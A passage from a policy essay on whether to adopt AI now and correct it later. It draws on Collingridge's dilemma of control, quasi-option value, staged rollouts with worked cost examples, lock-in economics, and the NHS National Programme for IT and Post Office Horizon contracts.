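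The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on national output and approved medical tools, but much less on programming. National output is the wrong measure for deciding whether to allow a system now and correct it later, because a team can come to depend on a tool years before it shows up in productivity statistics. It is more useful to know how often staff use the tool, for which tasks, and whether they still do those tasks without it, none of which can be learned from counts of users.

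### The cost of waiting

Others go further and argue that holding back is itself dangerous. David Mussington, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, makes this case in "The Deferral Trap", published by the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology in April 2026. His premise is that conditions are getting worse, whereas cautious organisations usually weigh the risks of adopting AI as if their situation would stay stable if they did nothing. State-linked hackers have already broken into American infrastructure and communications networks, and AI shortens the time needed to find and exploit a weakness.

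SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises the argument that delay adds to the risk in three ways. Attackers improve while defenders wait, the defenders' staff do not learn to check AI output and catch its failures because that skill comes from use, and the organisations that hold back have less say in the standards that others are writing. Mussington proposes "governed adoption", in which an organisation would start soon but require human judgement before any consequential output, trace claims to their sources, keep sensitive data under its own control and preserve independent audit records.

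The argument is strongest for cyber defence, where an opponent gains from delay. Hospitals choosing software to summarise patient records have no such opponent, and can learn from other hospitals' mistakes while prices fall. Even in cyber defence, the known attacks are evidence of a real danger, but not of how much harm a month's delay does. If late adopters can buy better tools and train faster than early adopters did, the gap between them need not keep widening.

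The case that prompted *The Deferral Trap* also involved restraint. The University of Maryland's notice of the paper begins with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its ability to attack software. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare first, which combined quick adoption by defenders with an early limit on everyone else.

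Caution also has a downside for public agencies. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that safeguards that look reasonable on paper work very differently in risk-averse bureaucracies. It recommends putting more effort into the government's capacity to use AI well and less into mandates.

### When control has caught up

Whether correction arrives in time is partly a historical question. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews about forty years of experience. He thinks Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Controlling a risk requires knowing what causes the harm and which changes would reduce it, and having the legal, political and practical ability to make those changes. Parson finds that each of these conditions varies a great deal from one kind of risk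 to another.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Ability to control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better managed** | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Good, because people can measure the materials or pollutants | Ordinary regulation works, often late | Industrial waste, fumes from burning fuel |
| Precaution built into equipment and routines | Limited, because disasters are rare and complicated | Strong, with skilled operators and several layers of backup | Nuclear power, aviation |
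| Extreme risks from research | Very poor | Strong, because public funders can halt the work | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
| **Harder to manage** | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Poor and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, damage to the ozone layer |
| Harm that runs through social behaviour | Poor, because it depends on how people respond | Weak, because there are many users and rules may limit their freedom | Smartphones, climate engineering |
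| Loosely defined technology | Poor, because one name covers many activities | Weak, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

Nuclear power illustrates how strong control can make up for limited knowledge. Parson estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl accident will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths, in addition to about 35 soon after it. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Three accidents on the scale of Chernobyl every year would have killed about 12,100 people a year, fewer than coal killed in 2010. Parson cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare.

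The successes only partly support correcting harms later. Regulators did catch up with pollution from products already in use. But in aviation and nuclear power, engineers put backups in place before the disasters they feared, and scientists paused the early genetic experiments while they assessed the danger. Parson himself recommends being more willing to act early under uncertainty and making the rules easy to tighten or loosen afterwards.

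He places AI among the hardest cases, but that fits AI as a broad category better than it fits every AI product. A lender's automated system may discriminate against some applicants, but the law already recognises that harm and auditors can measure it. An AI companion may harm a lonely person by making them withdraw from friends, which a regulator would find much harder to define or measure. Correcting harms after adoption is therefore a more reasonable plan for the lender's system than for the companion.

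### Thirty years of smog control

Car exhaust shows how long it can take to catch up with a harm. When heavy smog settled over Los Angeles in the 1940s, the region already relied on cars, and officials at first suspected factories. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turned fumes from cars and refineries into smog. Parson counts this among the newly discovered mechanisms of harm, which people dispute the longest.

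| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1943 | Los Angeles has its first notorious smog attack |
| Early 1950s | Haagen-Smit identifies the chemistry |
| 1963 models | California requires new cars to recycle fumes from the engine's crankcase |
| 1966 models | California limits tailpipe emissions |
| 1968 models | Federal limits begin |
| 1970 | Congress demands cuts of 90% in two pollutants, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, by the 1975 models |
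| 1975 models | Most new American cars have catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, but regulators have postponed the full cuts |
| About 1981 | New cars meet the strict limits |

About fourteen years passed between the discovery and the first tailpipe limits, and almost thirty before new cars were nearly as clean as Congress had demanded. Even then, old cars stayed on the road. If owners replaced a tenth of the fleet each year with cars that emitted a tenth as much, total emissions after five years would still be 55% of the original level, even without the increase in driving that actually occurred. Parson describes the contest between growing use and cleaner technology as close to a dead heat, perhaps slightly in favour of the environment.

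The regulators cleaned up car exhaust without reducing anyone's dependence on cars. It helped that inspectors could measure pollution at the tailpipe, that a few manufacturers made most of the vehicles, and that each model year gave regulators a new chance to require changes. An AI supplier can change a model for all its customers at once, without waiting for them to replace anything. But there is no equivalent of a tailpipe test for whether a doctor has stopped checking an AI system's advice.

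### Irreversible harm, victims and defenders

Late correction cannot undo every harm, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that it may not be possible at all in complex systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences in place before a shock arrives. Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, but it helps only when somebody can make a compelling case in advance, which nobody can do for the worst surprises. Smog was relatively easy to correct because the air clears soon after emissions fall, but cleaner air did not repair the damage already done to people's health.

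Learning by trial and error also harms people, often people who did not choose the trial. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across the public. The patients whose sepsis went unflagged had no part in choosing the software. Defenders of late correction answer that restraint also harms people by denying them useful products, which is true. They also answer that courts can make the seller pay, but this works only when a victim can prove the cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list uncertain causation among the limits of liability. A Los Angeles resident with bad lungs could not trace the damage to one car company. A patient suing over a missed diagnosis would have to show that the doctors would have made the diagnosis without the tool.

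A third difficulty is that a technology gains defenders once it is in use. Parson cites research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, which found that political pressure leads officials to interpret uncertain evidence optimistically, so fleets catch too much. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it.

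Parson's reply is that advocates of control often lose the first round or two and win later. As a product spreads, its harm becomes too large to dismiss, and engineers show that the remedy is affordable. That describes car exhaust well, but this pattern depends on the evidence improving while the arguments continue. With AI, some of the defenders are users, and the developers in METR's study who refused to work without it made the evidence worse.

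## The case for reversible decisions and conditional approval

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma of control was to choose technologies that are cheap to change, so that a wrong forecast does less damage, rather than to try to forecast better. He called a decision corrigible if people can quickly and cheaply discover that it was a mistake and correct it.

Genus and Stirling trace this approach to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot prove a theory but make progress by finding its errors. Collingridge thought that decisions, too, cannot be proved right and improve when people find their errors. No adviser can prove that an AI system will work, so it is more useful for a minister to ask how long it would take to notice that the system was failing, and how difficult or expensive it would then be to stop it.

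### Making mistakes cheaper

Collingridge defined control cost as the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. If a hospital replaces its typists with an AI system that writes up consultations, the control cost includes moving the records to another system and hiring typists again. It excludes the harm patients suffered before anyone noticed the problem. When nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge advised choosing the option with lower fixed costs, because the buyer has less to lose.

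Collingridge also preferred options that are insensitive to error, so that a wrong choice will "make little difference to the final pay-off". Suppose a ministry expects 50,000 officials to use an AI assistant. It can buy 50,000 licences for a year at £200 each, or pay £260 for each official who actually uses the assistant. If the forecast is right, the licences cost £10m and paying by use costs £13m. If only 20,000 officials use it, the licences still cost £10m, while paying by use costs £5.2m. With perfect foresight the ministry would have bought 20,000 licences for £4m, so the mistake costs it £6m if it bought licences and £1.2m if it paid by use. In return for that protection, it pays £3m more if the forecast is right. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

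Keeping options open means having several workable technologies, so that no single one becomes indispensable. Collingridge favoured systems made of many small units, since an operator can replace some of them without stopping the rest. He also noticed that competition does not guarantee a variety of technologies, because rivals can become so convinced that one technology is the future that they compete only to improve it. If a health service has three AI suppliers whose products all run on the same underlying model, it has little protection against a flaw in that model unless some clinics still do the work by hand.

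Collingridge found a trap in energy planning that he called the "hedging circle". Planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they assumed high growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers used more because supply was plentiful, which made the forecast seem right. Throughout, energy saving and smaller local generators looked riskier than large power stations.

Suppose a government buys enough AI capacity for ten million queries a day in case demand grows, while its staff send two million. Managers then have a reason to use AI for more tasks to justify the bill, and the rise in use seems to confirm that the extra capacity was needed. The government could avoid this by buying for current use with an option to buy more, and by weighing the risk of buying too much as carefully as the risk of buying too little.

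Croy objects that a buyer cannot price flexibility when it is supposed to be most useful. In the car's early years, for example, nobody could have priced monitoring exhaust fumes. Also, if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, a buyer who paid to be able to correct them has wasted the money. People in a hurry, such as researchers looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose a faster, less flexible route.

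Croy therefore proposes a weaker rule: some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. He applied it to the teaching software of the 1990s. Expert systems took over decisions such as marking a student's work, while decision-support systems gave teachers better information but left the decisions to them. He judged decision support easier to correct because a teacher can adapt at once to an unusual student. A hospital faces a similar choice between an AI system that suggests a diagnosis and one that issues it. The first is easier to correct only while doctors still reach their own conclusions.

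### Warning signs in a national contract

Collingridge studied nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated high-rise buildings and large irrigation schemes in developing countries, among other cases, for signs of inflexibility that a buyer can see before anything goes wrong. The signs were a long lead time, a large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. A long lead time means the buyer discovers mistakes later. Large units make each mistake bigger and leave fewer cases to learn from. In a capital-intensive project, the buyer has spent most of the money before seeing any result, and special infrastructure seldom has another use.

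All four could appear in a single seven-year contract for one AI system to summarise patient records in every public hospital in a country.

| Warning sign | How it would appear in the contract | A more flexible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Engineers spend two years connecting every hospital before anyone sees results | Hospitals with the simplest records start within months |
| Large unit size | All hospitals switch to one system together | Regions sign separate contracts with different start dates |
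| Capital intensity | The government pays for most of the work in advance | The government pays by use |
| Special infrastructure | The supplier converts the records to its own format and stores them | Hospitals keep the records in a common format |

A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot shows none of these signs. It can start within weeks, add one ward at a time, pay monthly and use the computers it already has. Yet the developers METR studied were reluctant to give up AI, even though their software was also easy to cancel. Collingridge drew his signs from buildings and machines, so they miss dependence that grows in people's habits and skills. An AI buyer could test for this dependence by taking the system away from a few teams for a week and seeing whether they can still do the work.

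Stopping a system is also different from undoing what it did. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, counts a technology as reversible if it can be stopped and its effects undone, and treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A country can close its reactors and still have waste that stays dangerous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. A benefits office can use a cancellation clause to switch off an AI system that scores claims, but the families the system wrongly turned down have already gone without the money. To reopen their cases, the office needs a record, kept from the first day, of which decisions the system influenced.

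Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC) recommends continuous monitoring and evaluation of AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), partly to prevent "technological or policy lock-in". Collingridge also wanted monitoring, which Croy thinks may be his most important idea. But monitoring only provides information, so it prevents lock-in only if somebody can act on a bad result without too much expense or disruption.

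### What a delay is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, reached a similar conclusion. They showed that an irreversible project should face a stricter test when better information may arrive later, because waiting for that information has value, known as quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, explains the concept with the example of a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming. The forest may contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material. In the chapter's invented figures, keeping the forest is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

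Suppose both cases are equally likely. Waiting is then worth the average of 320 and 140, which is 230. Promising today to keep the forest forever is worth the average of 320 and 60, which is 190. If clearing the forest now were worth 200, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare 200 with 190 and favor clearing. But the 200 should be compared with the 230 from waiting, so the government should wait. The quasi-option value is 30, the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments.

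Delay gains nothing if nobody will know more next year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that it matters how people learn. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing any of it, so the chance to learn more is a reason to wait. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In that case the need for information is a reason to allow some development, though a few wells may be enough.

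Hospitals buying AI are mostly in the same position as the oil company. As Epic's sepsis tool showed, somebody has to try such a system on real patients, but hospitals do not all have to try it at once.

Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as a reduction in a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", so an irreversible project can still be justified. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people care a great deal about keeping their consumption steady over time. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some conclusions change when a developer can build on part of a site. Software can usually be adopted in part too.

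Few researchers have measured quasi-option value. One study described in the OECD chapter found that quasi-option value justified more conservation of Costa Rica's tropical forests, but that ordinary valuation problems mattered more, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value they put on waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

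Collingridge would have distrusted the probabilities in these calculations because he thought people choose new technologies in ignorance, without knowing even the possible outcomes. The OECD answers that waiting may also improve estimates of the probabilities. That helps a buyer who can wait, but the buyer still has to guess at the start whether waiting is worthwhile.

### Approval with research, or only in research

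The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues developed rules of this kind for health services that must decide whether to pay for a new treatment. A service can offer the treatment to everyone while researchers keep studying it ("approval with research") or only to patients in a study ("only in research"). Both are forms of conditional deployment, or permission to use something on stated terms. Restricting the treatment to a study makes most current patients wait so that the service can make a better decision for later patients.

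The choice depends on whether research will still be possible after approval, since a treatment in general use is harder to test, and on whether the service can recover its costs if it reverses the decision. If a hospital buys a machine that should last ten years and abandons it after two, it loses most of the price unless it can resell the machine. By contrast, the service can usually stop paying for a drug. AI falls in between, because a hospital can stop paying the subscription but cannot recover what it spent on training staff and connecting the system to its records.

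| What the service expects | Research after approval | Costs it could not recover | Decision under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth the price | Possible | Small | Approval with research, if the research is worth its cost |
| Worth the price | Not possible | Small | Only in research, if better decisions later outweigh what today's patients lose |
| Worth the price | Possible | Large | Either, depending on how likely a reversal is |
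| Not worth the price | Either | Either | Only in research if a study could change the verdict, otherwise rejection |

In the second row, a treatment that looks like good value today may still be worth using only in a study, because approving it would make it impossible to find out whether it is good value.

### An example with 100 sites

Suppose a health service with 100 sites faces the same choice about an AI system over five years. There is a 0.6 chance that the system works, in which case each site gains £1m a year. Otherwise each site loses £1m a year. After the first year, the service learns whether the system works, and a site that then leaves pays £E million, where E is at most 4. Interest is ignored.

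If all 100 sites adopt at once and the system works, they gain £500m over five years. If it fails, they lose £100m in the first year and pay £100E million to leave. The expected value in millions of pounds is

0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × (100 + 100E) = 260 − 40E.

The service could instead start with ten sites. If the system works, those sites gain £10m in the first year, and then all 100 gain £400m over the remaining four. If it fails, the ten sites lose £10m and pay £10E million to leave. The expected value is

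0.6 × (10 + 400) − 0.4 × (10 + 10E) = 242 − 4E.

| Cost of leaving, per site | All 100 sites at once | Ten sites first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £260m | £242m |
| £0.5m | £240m | £240m |
| £1m | £220m | £238m |
| £2m | £180m | £234m |
| £4m | £100m | £226m |

Starting small is the better plan once leaving costs more than £0.5m a site. An extra site in the first year gains £0.2m on average that year, because it has a 0.6 chance of gaining £1m and a 0.4 chance of losing £1m. But it also brings a 0.4 chance of having to pay to leave. If leaving costs £0.5m, the expected payment is also £0.2m, which cancels the gain.

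Croy complained that Collingridge wanted people to pay for flexibility without asking how likely a mistake was. In this case, that likelihood affects which plan is better. If the service were 80% confident in the system, an extra site would gain £0.6m on average in the first year and have a 20% chance of having to leave. Adopting everywhere would be the better plan unless leaving cost more than £3m a site. The service doesn't need an exact figure for the cost of leaving. It only needs to know whether that cost is above or below the threshold.

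Leaving the system costs £4m a site, as much as four more years of losses, so the service gains nothing when monitoring shows that the system has failed. Monitoring is therefore not enough on its own.

The calculation for immediate adoption also assumes that the service will learn after a year whether adoption produces a gain or a loss. If every site adopts at once, evaluators may have no sites left to compare them with. In that case the sites would still expect an average gain and carry on for five years, and the plan would be worth 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500, or £100m, regardless of the cost of leaving. Starting with ten sites would then be worth at least £126m more. In the health economists' terms, approval with research would have failed because approval made the research impossible.

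Two of the assumptions favour starting small. The first is that ten sites are enough to show whether the system works, which may not be true. If the service needed 30, starting small would be worth £222m when leaving costs £2m a site, still more than the £180m from adopting everywhere. The second is that the evidence arrives within a year, but it may take longer, as medical trials of AI usually do. If it took two years, the other 90 sites would miss two years of possible gains, and starting small would be worth more than adopting everywhere only if leaving cost more than £1m a site. A supplier might also have replaced the model by then, so the service would need to check whether the result still applied.

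### Lost scale and lost time

Buying for everyone at once is often cheaper per user. Collingridge argued that large systems also have diseconomies of scale, because their mistakes take more time and money to correct. In the example, when leaving costs £2m a site, starting with ten sites is worth £54m more than immediate national adoption, so a supplier's discount for adopting nationally at once would have to exceed £54m to justify it. AI suppliers can offer some economies of scale, because one link to a national records system can serve every hospital. But the supplier has already built the model, and serving 100 hospitals does not require a bigger one.

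Genus and Stirling note that climate change and social injustice seem to require large changes quickly, and that Collingridge's small steps may be too slow. They reply that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that the tension remains. The OECD chapter points out that a government that postpones action on global warming avoids spending money it could not recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Waiting is then also a commitment, as it can be in cyber defence.

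### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Genus and Stirling's main criticism concerns power. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to help decide about it, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against stronger interests. In the example, the right decision depends on whether a site gains or loses £1m a year, and the answer can depend on who is counting. If an AI system saves a hospital £1.5m in staff time but causes errors that cost patients £2.5m, the managers will record a success despite a net loss of £1m. A pilot run by the managers would then lead to the wrong decision, even if it finished on time and at low cost.

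Collingridge distrusted experts who work for the promoters of a technology, and pointed out that the side with more money can hire more of them. Genus and Stirling describe a related danger that he called the "Kehoe" problem, after the main authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one scientist dominates a field, nobody is in a position to catch that scientist's errors. Collingridge proposed that rival groups share power, each with a veto.

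A veto makes a project harder to start, but it can also make one harder to stop. If doctors who rely on an AI system hold a veto, they can block its withdrawal as easily as patients could have blocked its adoption. To prevent this, the veto would need to apply to continuing the system as well as to adopting it. A contract can have the same effect through an extension point, a date on which it ends unless the buyer extends it, so anyone who wants to keep the system must make the case for it again.

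Reversibility also has opponents among project designers. A minister who wants a programme to survive the next election has good reason to make it expensive to cancel. Collingridge's warning signs would help critics recognise such a project but would not give them the power to change it. Genus and Stirling conclude that responsibility in innovation is often a struggle against established power, and that Collingridge's ideas should be combined with stronger forms of public participation.

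### Pilots that never end

A trial at ten sites is supposed to leave the buyer free to stop, but stopping gets harder once staff are used to the system, managers have announced it to the press, and other sites are asking for it before the results arrive. Conditional schemes in medicine have a mixed record of ending when they should.

Expanding a pilot whatever its result does more damage than failing to close one that loses money. In the example, starting small would still be worth £226m if the ten sites went on losing money for all five years. If the service always expands to all 100 sites, the plan is worth 0.6 × 410 − 0.4 × 410, or £82m. That is less than the £100m from adopting everywhere on the first day and learning nothing, because the service has delayed the gains and then ignored the evidence.

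More realistically, officials would sometimes ignore bad results, whether they began with a pilot or a full national launch. If leaving costs £2m a site and officials are equally likely to ignore a bad result under both plans, starting small is still the better choice unless that chance is above 75%. The service can lower the chance by publishing in advance what result would end the pilot, and by leaving the money for the other 90 sites out of the budget until the results are in.

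## What it costs to leave a system already in use

In the example of the health service with 100 sites, starting small was the better plan once leaving cost more than £0.5m a site. Buyers seldom know the cost of leaving when they sign, partly because it grows as staff build their work around the product. Economists have several explanations of how users become locked in, and they disagree about how often lock-in does harm.

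### Why an early lead can last

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two kinds of buyer arrive one at a time, in random order, and each buyer chooses once between two products. Each kind prefers a different product, but both products become more valuable as more people use them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, writes that in Arthur's account this increase in value comes from learning, the benefit of using what others use, and economies of scale.

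Suppose equal numbers of clinics and hospitals are choosing between two AI note-takers. Product A is worth 10 to a clinic and 5 to a hospital, and product B is worth 5 to a clinic and 10 to a hospital. Each earlier user of a product adds 2 to its value for everyone.

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
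| 2. Clinic | 12 | 5 | A | 2 and 0 |
| 3. Hospital | 9 | 10 | B | 2 and 1 |
| 4. Clinic | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5. Clinic | 16 | 7 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6. Hospital | 13 | 12 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth buyer would have chosen B if neither product had any users, but chooses A because it is already three users ahead. Every later buyer will choose A too. If more hospitals had bought early, B would have won. With these numbers, one product gets an unbeatable lead after nine buyers on average, and the two products are equally likely to win.

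The product that wins can also be the worse one. Suppose all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each user, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A. After 50 users A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 if the same 50 people had chosen it. Nobody wants to switch alone, because the first person to switch would give up a product worth 15 for one worth 4.

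Buyers in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model is better at explaining why newcomers follow the crowd than why existing users stay. It also assumes that the quality of each product stays the same, whereas AI suppliers replace their models every few months, which gives rivals repeated chances to overturn a lead. A lead is more likely to last in what surrounds an AI model, such as the software connected to it and its users' habits.

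### The dispute over the keyboard

The historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Manufacturers settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. Typists learned it because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

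In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for the Dvorak layout. They found that its designer, August Dvorak, had been the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. In a better-controlled 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak layout. The typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matching group given extra practice on QWERTY, and Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

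Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that the owner of a better product has a reason to help it overtake a worse one that is ahead. In the version of the model with identical buyers, the maker of B could pay the first 20 users a total of 63 to choose B, and later buyers would then choose it without a subsidy. The maker could recover the money from those later buyers.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues that economists have rarely shown harmful lock-in. It counts lock-in as a failure only if people could have known about a better option and switched to it for less than the improvement was worth. On this test, a buyer should keep its current system if a new one would be worth £3m more but switching would cost £4m.

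A high switching cost does not show that a buyer has made a mistake. Judging whether a switch is worthwhile also requires an estimate of how much better the alternative would be, and for AI systems that estimate seldom exists. If nobody has measured either system, a rule that critics must prove harm will favour whatever is already in place.

### Cheap entry and dear renewal

A switching cost has several parts, and only some of them appear on an invoice. In this invented example, a group of hospitals is moving its clinical notes from one AI supplier to another. The service costs about £10m for three years.

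| Part of the switching cost | What the hospitals have to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Export old notes, convert them and check for losses | £0.8m |
| Integration | Reconnect the new system to records, booking and billing | £1.0m |
| Lost know-how | Rewrite instructions and find the new system's typical errors | £0.5m |
| Retraining | Take staff off normal work to learn it | £0.7m |
| Parallel running | Pay for both systems for three months | £0.8m |
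| Procurement | Run a tender and obtain approvals | £0.2m |
| Total | | £4.0m |

Procurement costs little here but can take a year, during which the hospitals still depend on the old supplier.

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain how suppliers respond to such costs in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of the theory. Suppose the service costs any supplier £10m to provide for three years. At renewal, no rival will charge less than £10m, and moving would cost the hospitals another £4m, so the current supplier can ask for almost £14m. Suppliers foresee this and compete for the first contract, which one of them can bid £6m for and still break even over six years. The hospitals pay £20m in total, the same as if moving were free.

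In that case lock-in changes when the hospitals pay but not how much. But if only one supplier is credible, it has no reason to offer the discount, so the hospitals pay £10m and then £14m. They can also pay more if the switching cost rises after signing. If they connect the system to more of their software and leaving comes to cost £7m, the renewal price can rise to £17m, which no supplier allowed for in its first bid. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them, and cautiously favour policies that make rival products compatible.

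When an AI supplier retires a model, its customers face some of these costs even if they stay. If the hospitals would have to spend £1.2m anyway, moving to a rival at that moment would cost an extra £2.8m instead of £4m, and the current supplier's room to raise its price would shrink by £1.2m. The cheapest time to leave is therefore likely to be when the supplier changes the model.

### The NHS National Programme for IT

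The English National Health Service tried to buy electronic records for almost every hospital at once. The health department launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 and soon signed ten-year regional contracts with four suppliers. BT took London, Fujitsu the south, CSC the north-west and West Midlands, and Accenture two regions in the east and north-east.

Accenture left first, agreeing in 2006 to transfer its regions to CSC, repay £63m of the money it had received and keep £110m. In May 2008 the department ended Fujitsu's £896m contract after talks about new terms had failed. *The dismantled National Programme for IT in the NHS* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2013) reports that five years later the two sides were still in dispute and the department had spent £31.5m on legal and related costs.

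CSC was harder to leave. Its £3.1bn contracts were to bring the Lorenzo records system to 220 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Officials told MPs in 2011 that ending the contracts could cost more than completing them. That September the government announced that it was dismantling the programme, but CSC kept working. A new agreement in 2012 took away its exclusive rights in the region. By 2013 only 22 trusts were due to take Lorenzo, and none had a fully working version. The committee reported that the whole programme was forecast to cost £9.8bn, excluding the final cost of the Fujitsu dispute.

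The changes of supplier that worked were between companies that used the same software. Accenture and CSC both depended on the software company iSoft, and Fujitsu and BT both installed hospital records made by the American company Cerner. BT could therefore take over the southern hospitals that were already running Cerner's software. Those hospitals avoided most of the retraining and data conversion because they kept the same application, but they remained dependent on it after the supplier changed.

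Much of the programme stayed in use after it was cancelled. The NHS kept its email service, electronic prescriptions, the network for sharing X-rays and scans, and the Summary Care Record, a short digital record that independent researchers evaluated. It also kept the Spine, the central system that links the others. No one proposed going back to paper records. In 2014 the NHS's own IT body replaced BT's version of the Spine with one it had built itself, which was possible because the NHS had engineers who could do the work.

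### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office signed its contract with Fujitsu for Horizon, its branch accounting system, in July 1999. It later prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls that the system had wrongly recorded. It has been trying to replace Horizon for more than a decade. Briefly's *Post Office paid 600m to continue using bug-ridden Horizon IT system*, a digest of news reports, lists abandoned plans involving IBM and Amazon.

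The expected end of Fujitsu's role has moved several times.

| When | What the Post Office expected |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Fujitsu's contract would end in March 2024 |
| Autumn 2024 | An in-house replacement would let it switch Horizon off at the end of 2028 |
| November 2025 | The contract would end in March 2027, or 6 to 12 months later |
| Autumn 2026 | Fujitsu would hand over in summer 2027 |

Under the 2021 plan, the Post Office would pay £42m for one more year, as DCD's *Fujitsu wins £42 million Horizon IT contract extension with UK Post Office* reported. It also negotiated access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property to help it leave. By Fujitsu's account, the Post Office did not use the time well. In July 2024 the head of Fujitsu's Post Office account complained of "limited formal engagement" on planning the exit, in a letter later published by the public inquiry into the scandal,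 Walton (2024), *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*. Walton wrote that the Post Office was concentrating on an extension and needed to appoint an exit manager. The letter gives only one party's view, but an exit manager would cost far less than another year of Horizon.

By that autumn the Post Office wanted to keep Horizon for five more years, with the right to stop after three, for up to £180m. Its former transformation chief told the inquiry that the in-house replacement, New Branch IT, could not start reaching branches before June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. On 21 January 2025 the Post Office decided not to go ahead with the replacement in that form. It then sought outside suppliers through a £492m procurement, with £322.8m for a service provider and £169.2m for software, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms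 end of in-house NBIT system*.

In a public notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the Post Office explained why it was staying with Fujitsu. If it switched suppliers, it expected trouble moving the data, passing on know-how and keeping branches open, and it would have to pay two suppliers at once as well as exit costs. It described Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages, and said the system could not simply be handed to another supplier. The extension to March 2027 costs £41m.

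These reasons had a legal purpose. Procurement rules let a public body extend an old contract without competition if changing supplier would cause serious technical or economic difficulty and the extension is worth no more than half of the original contract. This makes it easier to justify keeping a system that is hard to leave. The Post Office calculated that its £41m extension was 4.8% of the original £846.7m. The limit applies to each extension separately, so a buyer can stay within it many times. The contract's total value has grown to £2.479bn, nearly three times the original, although that figure also allows for inflation and other changes.

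In May 2026 the Post Office chose two new suppliers, Accenture and OneView Commerce, but Fujitsu was to keep supporting Horizon until its formal exit, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. Accenture signed in June. OneView signed later, after Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) had reported another postponement. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office said it would introduce the new system in phases and was still working out the timetable. It has since agreed dates for Fujitsu to hand over in summer 2027, after the current extension runs out, so it will need more time from Fujitsu. At the present rate, each extra month would cost a little over £3m.

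Accenture will first run the existing Horizon system, taking over knowledge and key staff from Fujitsu, while it helps to build the replacement. The Post Office will therefore stop depending on Fujitsu before it stops depending on Horizon. This order avoids changing the supplier and the branch software at the same time, but it also means that the faulty system still has no replacement after 27 years. The Post Office may also come to depend on Accenture. In a separate notice, it justified giving Accenture a contract without competition by saying that only Accenture could do the work while keeping the service running safely for a later handover.

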